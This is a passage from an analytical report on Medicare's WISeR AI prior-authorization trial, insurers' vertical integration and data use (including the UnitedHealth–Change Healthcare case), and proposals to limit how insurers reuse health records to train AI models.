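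One request in the released status reports went unanswered for 83 days. In Ohio, one provider reported waiting more than six weeks for the tracking number that Medicare assigns to each request, and others described patients crying in pain. According to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, a billing mismatch led Medicare to refuse payment to Arizona doctors who already had Zyter's approval. Tahir (2026) reported in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer, spent ten hours on the road over two trips to get a spinal injection that used to take one trip. An April survey of 16 Washington hospitals found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to have within about two weeks.

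Many of these failures involved portals, letters and tracking numbers. They harmed patients, but they are better evidence of a rushed launch than of poor judgement by AI.

Two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI* (Madley and Wolf, 2026) reports that 47% of one company's decisions in Washington through 30 March were approvals. EFF identifies Virtix as the company that refused more requests than it approved.

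Medicare Advantage insurers' 2023 refusal rate of 6.4% is a poor benchmark for WISeR, because CMS chose the WISeR services on suspicion of waste. The Washington figure also counts decisions, so a patient whose doctor resubmitted a refused request can appear more than once. Even so, a refusal rate above half means that doctors were requesting a lot of care that Medicare does not cover, that they had not learned what paperwork to send, or that the company was too strict. An independent review of a random sample of refusals could distinguish between these explanations.

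The released documents also show that Palantir, a data-analysis company, is one of four companies in the consortium that runs Zyter's work in Arizona. Madley and Wolf, who reported this for an advocacy group that wants to end the trial, also say that applicants to WISeR named several large insurers as Palantir customers. Palantir's membership does not establish what it does in the consortium or whether its staff can see patients' notes. The HIPAA contracts and any agreements between the four companies would be the places to check.

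### The government's case

CMS argues that WISeR does not change what Medicare covers or pays, and only checks earlier whether care meets the existing rules. The agency cites an estimate that Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Unnecessary procedures also expose patients to risk.

CMS also points to its safeguards. Clinicians review refusals, CMS audits the companies' decisions, and a company loses its fee when a refusal is overturned. CMS says companies have a reason to decide correctly the first time, because they earn at most one fee per patient for the same service, however often the doctor resubmits. That is partly right, since resubmissions cost the company money, but the company loses nothing when a refusal discourages the doctor from trying again.

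The agency has evidence that prior authorization can cut spending. After it required approval for a group of outpatient services including eyelid surgery and botulinum toxin injections, half-yearly spending on them fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023. In an earlier trial of prior authorization for ambulance trips, evaluators found no rise in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. However, these results support prior authorization more than they support WISeR's fees, because the regional contractors that normally review Medicare's claims are paid for the cost of their reviews, not for refusals.

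Use of the WISeR services also fell as soon as the trial began, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. The researchers could not tell whether patients had needed the care they went without. CMS wanted use to fall, but wrongful refusals, delays and doctors no longer requesting approval would also reduce it. EFF's lawsuit made the figures on refusals public, and in June Democrats in Congress asked CMS to release more data, according to Olsen's (2026) *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*.

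### Who controls the system

| Part of control | Who holds it in WISeR | What limits that control |
|---|---|---|
| Data | CMS, which shares records with the companies | The public cannot see the contract terms on reuse |
| Objective | CMS writes the coverage rules; the companies build the software | Little is known about the companies' training data |
| Cut-off | The companies decide which requests software can approve | CMS audits and the rule on clinical review |
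| Place of use | CMS chooses the states and services | Congress can withdraw the money |
| Inspection and challenge | CMS can audit; doctors can resubmit | Patients can appeal only after a denied bill |

CMS has power over the companies because it pays them. It demanded explanations within weeks of the launch, and it can change the fee or end a contract. It also publishes the criteria that the companies must apply, so a doctor can argue from the same text as the reviewer. But the software remains private, and CMS chose a payment method that gives the companies a reason to refuse care. It could remove that incentive, for example by paying a fixed amount for each accurate decision.

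Expanding the trial could also weaken the public rules. CMS initially avoided urgent services, but an internal plan from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, air ambulances, MRI scans and drugs without public coverage criteria as possible additions. If CMS added those drugs, doctors would have no published standard for checking a refusal.

WISeR is weak evidence about the accuracy of private insurers' systems, which have often run for years, cover many more kinds of care and may apply the insurer's own criteria. The trial also introduced AI and prior authorization together, so comparing the six states with others cannot separate the effect of the software from that of requiring prior authorization. To separate them, CMS would need some regions where people review the same requests without AI. The lack of similar letters to private insurers does not suggest that they perform better, because outsiders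 cannot use federal public-records law to request an insurer's internal files.

### Attempts in Congress to stop the trial

In September 2025, three Democratic senators asked the administration to halt WISeR, and in December senators introduced a bill to block it. On 20 May 2026, Ron Wyden and 24 other Senate Democrats introduced a resolution to repeal it under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel an agency's rule by simple majorities, subject to the president's veto.

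GAO strengthened opponents' case in mid-2026 by concluding that CMS should have submitted the trial to Congress before it took effect. It also found that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. GAO's conclusion allowed a vote on a resolution to end the trial, but on 16 July the Senate refused by 46 votes to 50 to take it up, according to Medical Economics' *Doctors cheer payment bill as Senate keeps AI prior auths in Medicare* (2026). Olsen (2026) reported in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* that the vote followed party lines.

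In June, the House's Republican-led Appropriations Committee moved to block the trial with a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR or any similar programme in traditional Medicare. In *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*, Olsen (2026) called the move another sign of lawmakers' concern. The bill stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap law that left the trial running.

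That law expires on 11 December 2026, and Democrats take control of both houses on 3 January 2027. A separate repeal would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. A ban on funding is more likely to pass, because Congress can attach it to a spending bill that the government needs to keep operating, and a Republican-led committee has already approved such a ban.

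## Insurers' ownership and bargaining power

In private insurance, one corporate group often both pays for care and reviews it, whereas in Medicare's trial the government pays and outside companies review. UnitedHealth Group owns UnitedHealthcare, which covered about 50 million people in 2022, and Optum, which runs clinics, provides pharmacy services and sells software and analysis to hospitals and rival insurers. UnitedHealth Group also bought naviHealth, which reviews nursing stays, and Change Healthcare, which transmits claims between providers and insurers. Cigna owns EviCore, which reviews coverage requests for other insurers, and CVS Health and Elevance Health have also bought review companies, according to *Ban Prior Authorization* (Garden-Monheit and Freer, 2026), a brief from the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate concentration.

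A clinic has clinical notes, a clearinghouse has the bills that other insurers receive, and a review company has requests paired with decisions. An insurer that could combine these records would have much better data for a model than its own claims provide.

### Which records can move inside a group

HIPAA does not give sister companies a general right to share records. If a clinic and an insurer are separate legal entities, sharing a record between them is a disclosure that needs a legal basis, even if they have the same owner.

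| Movement inside the group | Does HIPAA allow it without the patient's authorization? |
|---|---|
| Clinic sends notes to support a bill or request from the insurer's member | Yes, for payment |
| Clinic sends a member's chart to the insurer for quality work or care coordination | Yes, for operations |
| Clinic sends the insurer the chart of someone it has never covered, for the insurer's business planning | No |
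| Clearinghouse sends the insurer a rival's identifiable claims, for the insurer's own use | No |
| Review company uses a rival's identifiable requests to improve the sister insurer's model | Not unless the contracts allow pooling and the analysis serves each contributor's operations |
| Analytics company sends the insurer properly de-identified claims | Yes, because HIPAA no longer applies |

Commonly owned covered entities can loosen some of these limits by designating themselves as a single covered entity under section 164.105(b) of the HIPAA rules. Records that pass between them then stay within one organisation, which may use them for its own operations. Section 164.504(g) still restricts the records of people who are only members or only patients to purposes related to the service they receive, but it does not place that restriction on the records of people who are both.

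Suppose the woman with back pain has UnitedHealthcare insurance and sees a doctor at an Optum clinic. If the two companies were separate under HIPAA, the clinic could not send her notes to the insurer for business planning. If they had designated themselves as one entity, HIPAA's text would appear to let the insurer use the notes for that purpose, subject to the minimum necessary duty. The group must document the designation but doesn't need permission from patients or regulators.

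Buying a company can also bring in records, because HIPAA counts the sale or merger of a covered entity as a health care operation. UnitedHealth's $3.3 billion purchase of Amedisys, a home health and hospice company, cleared Justice Department review, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Warren Calls to Break Up UnitedHealth After $3.3B Amedisys Deal Clears DOJ* (2026). Staff who visit patients at home see which of them have help there.

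HIPAA's security rules also require a clearinghouse inside a larger organisation to protect its electronic records from unauthorized access by the rest of that organisation. But HIPAA protects patients, not insurers' business secrets. Its Safe Harbor method requires removing a patient's name and member number, but not the insurer's name or the price it paid, so de-identified claims can still reveal how a rival insurer decides on and pays for care. Contracts, antitrust law and the organisation's own policies have to protect that information.

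A company that administers an employer's plan can face the same temptation. In September 2026 the Ohio Chamber of Commerce sued UnitedHealthcare, which ran the chamber's health benefits programme. The chamber alleges that the insurer used confidential information from that role to steer small businesses into its own plans (Emerson, 2026, *Ohio Chamber sues UnitedHealthcare over alleged effort to poach members*). The court has not decided whether this happened.

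### The Justice Department's case against the Change Healthcare purchase

In January 2021 UnitedHealth agreed to buy Change Healthcare for about $13 billion. Change ran the country's largest clearinghouse, which handled just over half of all commercial medical claims. Its contracts let it use about half of that data for other purposes, so UnitedHealth would gain rights over roughly a quarter of all commercial claims. For many of UnitedHealthcare's main rivals, those rights would cover between 12% and 21% of claims.

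The Justice Department, New York and Minnesota sued to stop the purchase in February 2022. One of their claims concerned rivals' data. As the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2022) sets it out, the claim had four steps:

1. Optum would gain new access to rival insurers' claims data, and new rights to use it.
2. Optum would have a reason to share the data, or lessons drawn from it, with UnitedHealthcare.
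3. Rivals would expect this and invest less in new ideas that UnitedHealthcare could copy.
4. Less innovation would mean substantially less competition.

The government's expert said the data could reveal how rivals reviewed care, paid providers, built their networks, processed claims and assessed risk. A rival's paid and denied bills contain much of this. If an insurer pays for a spinal scan only after six weeks of therapy, the pattern will show up across 50,000 claims, even if the insurer never published the rule.

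ProPublica described internal documents that supported the government's suspicion. In January 2020 the consulting firm McKinsey told UnitedHealth that it could use Change's claims data to "optimize benefit design" for UnitedHealthcare. The team working on the purchase repeated the idea to the chief executive that April. Another internal document warned that some uses of the data could raise antitrust concerns.

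Judge Carl Nichols nevertheless ruled for UnitedHealth in September 2022. He accepted the first step for the sake of argument but found serious weaknesses in all four. Optum already received similar data from rivals that bought its services, and the government had not measured how much of Change's data would be new to it. About 220 of the country's 230 insurers were OptumInsight customers. The judge found no evidence that Optum had ever passed their data to UnitedHealthcare.

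He also found that UnitedHealth had more to lose than to gain, because outside customers had brought Optum about $63 billion in revenue the year before and might leave if they stopped trusting it. Employees of Cigna, Aetna and Anthem testified that the purchase would not make their companies compete or innovate less. The government called no rival insurer to testify otherwise.

The ruling was a reasonable application of antitrust law, which required the government to show that harm to competition was likely. It did not settle whether the arrangement was good for patients. An insurer could use a rival's data to copy its strictest review rules without slowing anyone's innovation, and the government's legal claim would not have covered that harm. The government's expert also argued that customers would never learn of misuse. The judge called this speculation, but misuse would be hard to detect.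 A rival can audit Optum's security, yet it cannot easily tell whether its claims data influenced a rule that UnitedHealthcare adopted two years later.

The government also objected because Change's software for checking claims automatically had nearly 70% of its market and Optum owned the other leading product. To address this, UnitedHealth agreed to sell Change's software to the private-equity firm TPG for $2.2 billion. It kept the clearinghouse and its data rights.

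### What the firewall promises cover

A firewall here is a company policy, backed by access controls, that keeps one business unit from seeing or using another's information. UnitedHealth has had a general antitrust firewall policy since 2007. In May 2022, three months after the government sued, it issued one specifically for OptumInsight and Change.

The 2022 policy bars staff from sharing external customers' competitively sensitive information with UnitedHealth units that compete with those customers, or using it to benefit those units. It also requires separate storage of this information and limits access to employees who need it for their work. Many customer contracts add similar duties and let customers audit how Optum protects their data.

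Training a model for UnitedHealthcare alone on Aetna's sensitive claims data would break the policy's ban on use, even if no UnitedHealthcare employee ever saw a claim. The words quoted in the judgment do not clearly cover a model that OptumInsight trains on many insurers' claims and sells to all of them, including UnitedHealthcare. Such a model would benefit the customers who supplied the data as well as the sister insurer.

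The policy's main limit is that it protects only other companies' commercial information. It does not stop UnitedHealthcare from using its own members' records in any way HIPAA allows, and it gives patients no rights. UnitedHealth can amend the policy. The judge acknowledged this but thought the company's financial interests would keep the policy in place.

UnitedHealth completed the purchase about two weeks after the ruling. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Justice Department had opened a new antitrust investigation into the relationships between UnitedHealth's businesses, including Optum, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse. An investor lawsuit then alleged that UnitedHealth "never established proper firewalls" between Optum and its insurer (Becker's Payer Issues, *Lawsuit alleges UnitedHealth failed to disclose antitrust investigation*).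 CalPERS, California's public employee pension fund, has also accused the company of misleading investors about the firewalls (Star Tribune, *Lawsuit alleges securities fraud, profit-boosting scheme at UnitedHealth Group*). A judge has let a smaller version of the CalPERS suit proceed (Claims Journal, *Judge Rules UnitedHealth Must Face Shareholder Suit by CalPERS*, 2026), but that ruling does not establish that any allegation is true.

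A third suit instead provides modest evidence in UnitedHealth's favour. Two shareholders, a Swedish asset manager and Rhode Island's public pension fund, alleged in 2024 that the firewalls had never existed. They then spent about a year obtaining internal company records. *UnitedHealth Shareholder Lawsuit* (Potter, 2026), written by a critic of the company, reports that their amended complaint of August 2026 no longer relies on that allegation. If the records had shown that there were no firewalls, the shareholders would probably have kept the claim.

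The amended complaint alleges that UnitedHealth rushed to combine Change with Optum so that a court could not easily separate them, and that the rush left Change's systems vulnerable. Attackers broke into Change in 2024 through a server that did not require multifactor authentication, a second check on a user's identity. According to the complaint, the attack exposed 190 million people's information. Even if the firewalls kept rivals' data from UnitedHealthcare, they did not reduce the danger of holding so many records in one place.

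UnitedHealth's analytics business, then called Ingenix, once ran a database that insurers used to decide how much to pay for out-of-network care. New York's attorney general found in 2008 that insurers, including UnitedHealth, had manipulated the database. A Senate staff report found that insurers removed high charges from the data they submitted, which lowered what they paid and left patients with larger bills. UnitedHealth agreed to hand the data to an independent non-profit. ProPublica reports that the Change trial did not explore this history, although it shows how an insurer can profit from controlling data that other companies treat as neutral.

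### How the other actors compare

Insurers are strong in all five parts of control because they pay the bills. A hospital may have better clinical information, but it depends on the insurer for payment.

| Actor | Data | Objective | Cut-off | Place of use | Inspection and challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Claims from every provider, and notes it collects | Sets it or chooses a vendor's | Sets it | Chooses, within the law | Can examine its own system and demand providers' notes |
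| Hospital | Full charts, but only for its own patients | Sets it for its own tools | Sets it for its own tools | Chooses for its own tools | Can appeal, but sees decisions and not scores |
| Record-system vendor, such as Epic | Hospitals' charts, under contract | Designs tools that hospitals and insurers share | Usually leaves it to clients | Determines what the software can do | Can see how data moves through its system |
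| AI vendor, such as Palantir | Clients' data, under contract | Builds to clients' orders | Usually leaves it to clients | Clients choose | Knows how the system works, while outsiders do not |
| Patient | A right to copies of records | No say | No say | No say | Can appeal a denial |

Epic's power comes from its position between hospitals and insurers. Hospitals control their relationship with patients, but a hospital can withhold the notes from a particular visit from an insurer only if Epic's software allows it. Epic also sells the link through which insurers receive the notes. It has no obvious reason to favour insurers over hospitals, its main customers, but it gains when both depend on its system.

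Palantir sells to hospitals and, apparently, to insurers. According to Madley and Wolf, applicants to Medicare's WISeR trial wrote that Aetna, Cigna, Humana and Blue Shield of California use Palantir's products, including for "secure data integration and decision support". The applicants were describing other companies, and "decision support" could mean anything from staff planning to coverage review.

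More is public about Palantir's hospital clients than about its insurer clients. Popular Democracy and American Friends Service Committee's *Palantir in Healthcare* (2026), a factsheet by two groups that want hospitals to drop the company, lists HCA Healthcare and Cleveland Clinic among its clients. Nebraska Medicine uses Palantir's software to respond to denied claims, and MaineHealth uses it to automate communication with insurers. A vendor that serves both hospitals and insurers could learn a great deal about how each behaves, but nothing public shows that Palantir has combined their data. What it may do with the data depends mostly on its contracts. Its contract with New York City's public hospitals let it de-identify patients' information and use it for purposes other than research. The hospitals dropped the contract in March 2026 after a public campaign.

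### The case for insurers' control

An insurer receives bills from many providers, so it can see patterns that no single clinic can, such as three doctors prescribing opioids to the same patient or two hospitals scanning the same knee a week apart. This also makes fraud easier to find. A laboratory that bills for tests on patients who never visited a doctor may look normal to each clinic named on its claims but highly unusual to the insurer.

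Automated checking has a long and mostly uncontroversial history. Large insurers receive millions of claims a day, and their software checks each one within milliseconds for duplicates, errors and conflicts with coverage rules. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that before such software existed, insurers often paid claims first and tried to recover the money later. If insurers had to return to that practice, people who pay premiums would bear the cost.

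AHIP, the insurers' trade association, set out its position on AI most fully in a letter to a senator, *Exploring Congress’ Framework for the Future of AI* (2023). It says insurers use AI to find fraud, identify patients whose health may soon decline, notice missing care and speed up approvals. It supports rules that vary with risk, and it wants regulators to measure results instead of opening the technology to "outside reviews or audits". It also warns against defining AI so broadly that the rules cover products that just follow algorithms. The narrower definition it favors would probably leave out Cigna's PxDx. The letter is three years old, but the insurers' 2025 pledge did not deal with outside audits, so AHIP's objection to them remains.

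Measuring results would catch some errors that reading the code would miss. But it requires results that someone outside the company can check, and insurers do not have to report which decisions software recommended.

The argument that insurers deserve control because they bear the cost also has weaknesses. In self-funded plans, the employer pays for the care. In commercial insurance, federal law limits profit by requiring insurers to spend at least 80% or 85% of premiums on care and quality improvement, depending on the market. If an insurer's parent group also owns clinics, some of that spending returns to the group as revenue. For example, an insurer that pays its sister clinics $40 million more for the same care can count the increase as spending on patients. CalPERS alleges that UnitedHealth avoided the profit limit this way. Healthcare Dive's *Payer/provider relationships* cites a study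 that found prices rose at surgery centres after Optum acquired them. This fits the allegation, but the increase could also reflect ordinary gains in bargaining power.

Ownership can change what an insurer wants its model to predict. An independent insurer gains when a patient has an operation at the cheapest good facility. An insurer that owns a surgery centre may gain more by approving the operation there and questioning it elsewhere. Regulators who looked only at the total denial rate would not notice this difference in treatment.

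### Do hospitals' own AI tools restore the balance?

Hospitals and doctors are buying AI too. Mello and colleagues report that people have likened the result to an arms race. Tools for providers gather clinical evidence, fill in insurers' forms and help with appeals. Other tools draft notes and suggest billing codes. Most vendors sell mainly to either insurers or providers, but some sell shared systems to both.

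Many wrongful denials stand only because appealing costs too much, so software that lowers the cost could give hospitals leverage. Suppose an insurer denies 200 bills of $150, and each appeal has a 50% chance of success. If each appeal takes $100 of staff time, the hospital would recover only $75 on average, so it doesn't appeal and the insurer keeps $30,000. If software cuts the cost to $20, the hospital appeals all 200 denials, spending $4,000 to recover about $15,000. If each appeal also costs the insurer $50 to review, its gain from the denials falls to about $5,000.

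The two sides now spend $14,000 disputing $30,000, where previously they spent nothing. Whether the tools helped depends on how the insurer responds. If it corrects its denials in advance, the appeals and their costs disappear. If it automates its review of appeals instead, both sides keep paying for software, and patients and employers cover the cost through higher premiums.

The available evidence is thin and inconclusive. Healthcare Dive lists a study that found more denials were being overturned on appeal. This could mean that hospitals' appeals were improving or that insurers' first decisions were getting worse. In 2025, hospitals reported to the American Hospital Association that staff time had risen, which suggests that any savings from their own tools had not yet outweighed the growth in work.

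Hospitals' billing software does not reduce an insurer's power to refuse care. It can recover money a hospital is owed by finding a diagnosis that a doctor treated but forgot to code. It can also raise costs by encouraging doctors to record conditions that made no difference to the patient's care, so that the hospital gets paid more for the same work. New York City's public hospitals hired Palantir to scan patients' notes and improve their Medicaid billing, so any extra money would have come from a public programme.

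Hospitals' tools also leave insurers with the most important parts of control. A better letter can show that a patient meets the criteria, but the insurer still writes the criteria and sets the cut-off. Small practices, which have fewer staff to handle requests, may not be able to afford the tools. Patients benefit only when their interests match the hospital's. A hospital has a strong reason to appeal an unpaid $40,000 operation, but much less reason to fight for a patient's eight extra sessions of physical therapy at another clinic.

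Optum, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, sells billing services to providers and claims software to insurers, so both sides may be buying from the same group. Madley and Wolf found patent filings by UnitedHealth subsidiaries for systems that write prior authorization requests, decide them, appeal the denials and review the appeals. The filings do not show that UnitedHealth uses such a system, since companies patent many things they never build. But a hospital that used one to appeal a denial by UnitedHealth's insurance arm would be relying on that insurer's sister company to argue against it.

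### Proposals to separate the companies

The most far-reaching proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Break Up Big Medicine Act*, which Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced on 10 February 2026. It would make it illegal for the owner of a health care provider to also own an insurer, a pharmacy benefit manager (a company that runs drug coverage for health plans), or a drug or device wholesaler. Groups that own both would have one year to sell one side or the other. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, the inspector general of HHS and state attorneys general could sue, and individuals could claim triple damages.

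The bill followed congressional hearings in January at which lawmakers questioned the heads of five insurance groups about vertical integration, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *Senators introduce bill to break up vertically integrated insurers*. A narrower 2024 bill by the same senators, focused on pharmacy benefit managers, never got out of committee, according to BenefitsPRO's *Bipartisan bill could break up many kinds of health care companies* (2026). The new bill has not become law and will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

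The bill's effect on data would be partly accidental. Its opening findings concern prices, steering patients to sister companies and inflated Medicare payments, and do not mention medical records. The bill does not name clearinghouses or review companies, but it also bars insurers from owning a "management services organization", which it defines as a company with an agreement to provide services such as billing, coding or information technology to a provider. Read literally, that definition includes Change Healthcare, which sells such services to hospitals. It probably excludes a review company that works only for insurers, as EviCore largely does.

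The main objection to the bill is that it would also break up organisations that few people want broken up. Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026) warns that the bill's ambiguities could force long-established integrated systems, which run both hospitals and health plans, to sell one or the other. In these systems, a doctor and the plan can share a budget and a record, and a patient may never see a prior authorization form. Exempting non-profit systems, or plans whose members mostly use the system's own doctors, would answer part of the objection, though the large groups would try to qualify.

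Separating insurers from their clinics would also restrict data flows only partly. HIPAA would still permit an independent clinic to send its notes to the insurer for payment, quality work and care coordination, but the clinic would have its own reasons to refuse the optional disclosures. The insurer could no longer merge its records with the clinic's under a single legal designation, or use its clinics to compel records from other hospitals under the national exchange network's treatment code.

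Garden-Monheit and Freer propose a ban on most prior authorization. They also propose a narrower measure, under which Congress and the states would forbid insurers to own, or be affiliated with, any company that decides prior authorization requests. An independent reviewer would decide the requests instead, and its pay could not depend on how many it refused. No federal bill like this has yet become law.

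The rule on how reviewers are paid may matter more than the rule on who owns them. naviHealth was reviewing UnitedHealthcare's nursing stays before UnitedHealth bought it. The companies in Medicare's trial earn fees for refusals, although the government owns none of them. An independent reviewer also has a reason to please an insurer if it wants its contract renewed. Separating reviewers from insurers would help most if someone other than the insurer chose the reviewer, as happens with external appeals in many states.

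Regulators could follow the model of the Ingenix settlement and require an insurer that owns a clearinghouse to transfer rivals' claims data, and the right to reuse it, to an independent body. This would not require breaking up the whole group. The clearinghouse could still carry claims, but its owner could not mine them. An insurer would object that it paid for those rights, but the government's stated reason for worrying about the purchase was that the insurer would gain them.

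## Proposals to limit what insurers can collect and reuse

Breaking up the big insurance groups would not change HIPAA's permissions. An independent insurer could still collect clinical notes to decide coverage requests and then reuse them for its own operations. Other proposals would change the rules for the records at different stages between the clinic and the insurer's AI model.

| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | Step it would block | Effect on control |
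|---|---|---|---|
| Bar insurers from training on records they received for payment | Advocates' proposal | Reuse of notes the insurer already holds | Weakens the insurer's hold on data and changes what its models can learn to predict |
| Apply the minimum necessary duty to AI | A Senate committee has approved a bill | Loading whole charts into a model | Reduces the data, but not the insurer's choice of purpose |
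| Keep patient data to its "intended and stated purpose" | Law in California, Maryland and some other states | Possibly reuse, depending on how regulators read it | Gives state regulators a reason to inspect reuse |
| Ask patients before training | Advocates' proposal | Use of records from patients who have not agreed | Gives patients a say over data only |
| Delete models built on misused data | Used against companies outside health insurance | Continued use of the model | Can take a system out of service |
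| Require a public permit for secondary use | European Union law, mostly from 2029 | Private deals over pooled records | Gives a public body control over access to pooled data |

None of these would change who sets the cut-off.

### Barring insurers from training on payment records

HHS wrote HIPAA's definition of health care operations, so it could narrow the definition without a new act of Congress. It could delete the phrase on developing or improving "methods of payment or coverage policies", but that would also stop an insurer from checking how many back-pain patients recovered without a scan before relaxing a coverage rule. A narrower amendment would keep the definition's list of activities but exclude training a model to help decide other people's coverage. The final rule of November 2026 is not known to make either change.

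The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group unrelated to the software company Epic, goes further. Its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), sent to HHS, would limit the use of health information for training AI to peer-reviewed research in the public interest. Researchers would need each person's consent or an approved waiver. An insurer's private model of nursing stays would not qualify. An insurer could still work with a university that published the research and then use the resulting model, but outsiders could read how it worked.

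EPIC also recommends that insurers not use "consumer health information" in AI systems that make significant decisions about health care. If the term includes medical records, the recommendation conflicts with the California law that EPIC praises in the same document, which requires AI tools to use the patient's clinical history. The recommendation makes more sense for data from apps and data brokers, which an insurer does not need when deciding whether to cover a scan.

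Congress could borrow wording from Maryland's consumer privacy law. With some exceptions, the law lets a company process sensitive data only if this is "strictly necessary to provide or maintain a specific product or service" that the consumer requested. It exempts records that HIPAA protects. If the same test applied to insurers, an insurer could run a model on a woman's request for an MRI scan, because she asked for the decision, but could not train a model on her notes to decide other people's requests.

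Insurers could still build models by paying clinicians to judge invented cases, or by training on published appeal decisions, as Gartner did with the New York and California data. They could also give a general language model their written criteria without training it on members' records. That model would not copy the strictness of the insurer's past reviewers, although the insurer would still write the criteria.

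A ban on reusing health records would need an exception for testing. Obermeyer and colleagues could show that a risk score underestimated Black patients' needs only because they had both claims and clinical records. If the ban covered every use of records in developing a model, insurers could decline to look for such errors and cite privacy as the reason. Regulators could allow testing if insurers keep the results for inspection.

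### Smaller feeds

Some reforms would reduce the number of records that reach the insurer without changing the permitted purposes. Under HIPAA, a hospital may usually treat an insurer's request as the minimum necessary, so it has little reason to trim an automatic feed. HHS could withdraw that permission for bulk feeds and require an open approval request or a named quality measure for each patient. If an insurer has 40,000 members who use one hospital, and the hospital requests approval for 3,000 of them in a year, a feed tied to requests would deliver 3,000 charts instead of 40,000.

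California already has a version of this rule for coverage decisions. An insurer deciding a request may ask only for information that is "reasonably necessary to make the determination". The rule does not cover data feeds for quality measurement or risk adjustment, so an insurer could obtain the rest of the chart by citing those purposes. It could also write longer questionnaires.

### The Health Information Privacy Reform Act

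The most advanced federal bill mostly concerns companies other than insurers. Senator Bill Cassidy, the Republican chair of the Senate health committee, introduced the Health Information Privacy Reform Act in November 2025 to protect data held by health apps, wearable device makers and similar businesses. As introduced, the U.S. Congress' *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* (2025) applies its main duties to a "regulated entity", a term that excludes HIPAA's covered entities and business associates.

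One clause of the bill discussed in the Petrie-Flom Center's *A New Bill Would Extend Health Privacy Law to Your Phone* would affect insurers directly, although the article is nearly right to conclude that HIPAA would go on governing doctors and health plans as before. As introduced, the bill directed HHS to publish guidance on how the minimum necessary duty applies to AI. The committee rewrote the bill and approved it 22–0 on 30 July 2026, and the new version would require binding regulations within a year of enactment.

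Those regulations would cover the use of protected health information, the kind insurers hold, to "train, develop, validate, modify, or operate" a model. *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA* (Budhraja, 2026), a blog post for a health-data vendor, quotes the clause and notes that "operate" extends it to systems already in use. HHS would also have to review the rules at least every three years, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026).

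HHS could use this power to settle whether an insurer may demand a whole chart because software can read it easily. When an insurer runs a model, HHS could require it to supply only the parts of the record relevant to its criteria. For training, HHS could ask developers to show how much data they need. If a model trained on 50,000 scan requests performs as well as one trained on 500,000, the other 450,000 were not necessary.

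The minimum necessary duty does not depend on whether a purpose is acceptable, so HHS could write the regulations without deciding whether training counts as operations. The word "validate" creates a risk because a strict limit on test data would make it harder to find errors that affect small groups of patients.

An insurer could also avoid the regulations by de-identifying its records first. The rewritten bill would make this harder for the companies it mainly regulates by requiring at least an expert determination instead of accepting HIPAA's Safe Harbor method. It would also prohibit re-identification. It is unclear whether the tougher standard would apply to insurers, since most of the bill's duties do not. Even if it did, a large insurer could afford to hire an expert.

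The bill has been on the Senate calendar since 4 August, according to the action list in the International Foundation of Employee Benefit Plans' *Health Information Privacy Reform Act*. It will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. A new version would have a reasonable chance of passing despite the change of majority, since Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, cosponsored the bill and nobody on the committee spoke against it. Even if the new version passed, the AI rules would probably not arrive before 2028.

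Courts might also strike the rules down. A federal judge in Texas threw out HHS's 2024 privacy rule on reproductive health in June 2025, according to the Petrie-Flom Center. An explicit instruction from Congress would give HHS stronger legal authority than it had for that rule, though lawsuits could still challenge the details.

A separate federal proposal, a response to the spread of chatbots in health care, would ban the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems (Ofonagoro, 2026, *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data*). The ban would not affect an insurer that trains its own model on its own claims, because the insurer does not sell the data.

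### What "intended and stated purpose" means in state law

Several states have added limits on the use of patient data to their laws on AI in utilization review. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) requires insurers that use such tools to ensure that "patient data is not used beyond its intended and stated purpose", consistent with HIPAA and the state's medical confidentiality law. The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 820* (2025) has almost the same wording but refers only to HIPAA. Maryland's governor signed it on 20 May 2025, according to Bill Sponsor's *Maryland House Bill 820* (2025), and it took effect that October.

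Neither clause makes clear who states the purpose, or where. In the case of the 81-year-old man with the broken hip, the nursing facility sent his progress notes to get his stay approved. His lawyer could argue that the stated purpose was to decide his coverage, so training a model on the notes goes beyond it. The insurer could answer that its privacy notice also lists operations as a purpose, which HIPAA allows.

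The words "consistent with" HIPAA favour the insurer, but courts usually avoid readings that leave part of a law with no effect. A clause that allowed everything HIPAA allows might seem to have no effect, but legislatures sometimes repeat a federal duty so that their own regulators can enforce it. If the clause does this, it gives a state insurance regulator power to ask where an insurer's training data came from, even if it adds no new limit.

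California's version has a better chance of blocking reuse because of the state's confidentiality law. The California Legislature's *SB 81* summarises that law as barring health plans, with exceptions, from using medical information for any purpose "not necessary to provide health care services to a patient". An insurer could hardly argue that training a model to review other people's requests is necessary to care for the man with the broken hip, so it would have to find an exception that fits.

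An insurer in either state could try to get around the clause in several ways. It could name model development in its notices and request forms, which would make training a stated purpose. It could de-identify the notes and argue that they are no longer patient data. It could train on records from members in other states and use the finished model in California. Self-funded employer plans are largely exempt from state insurance law. KFF reports that the Trump administration has asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws while keeping general consumer protection laws.

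### Asking patients first

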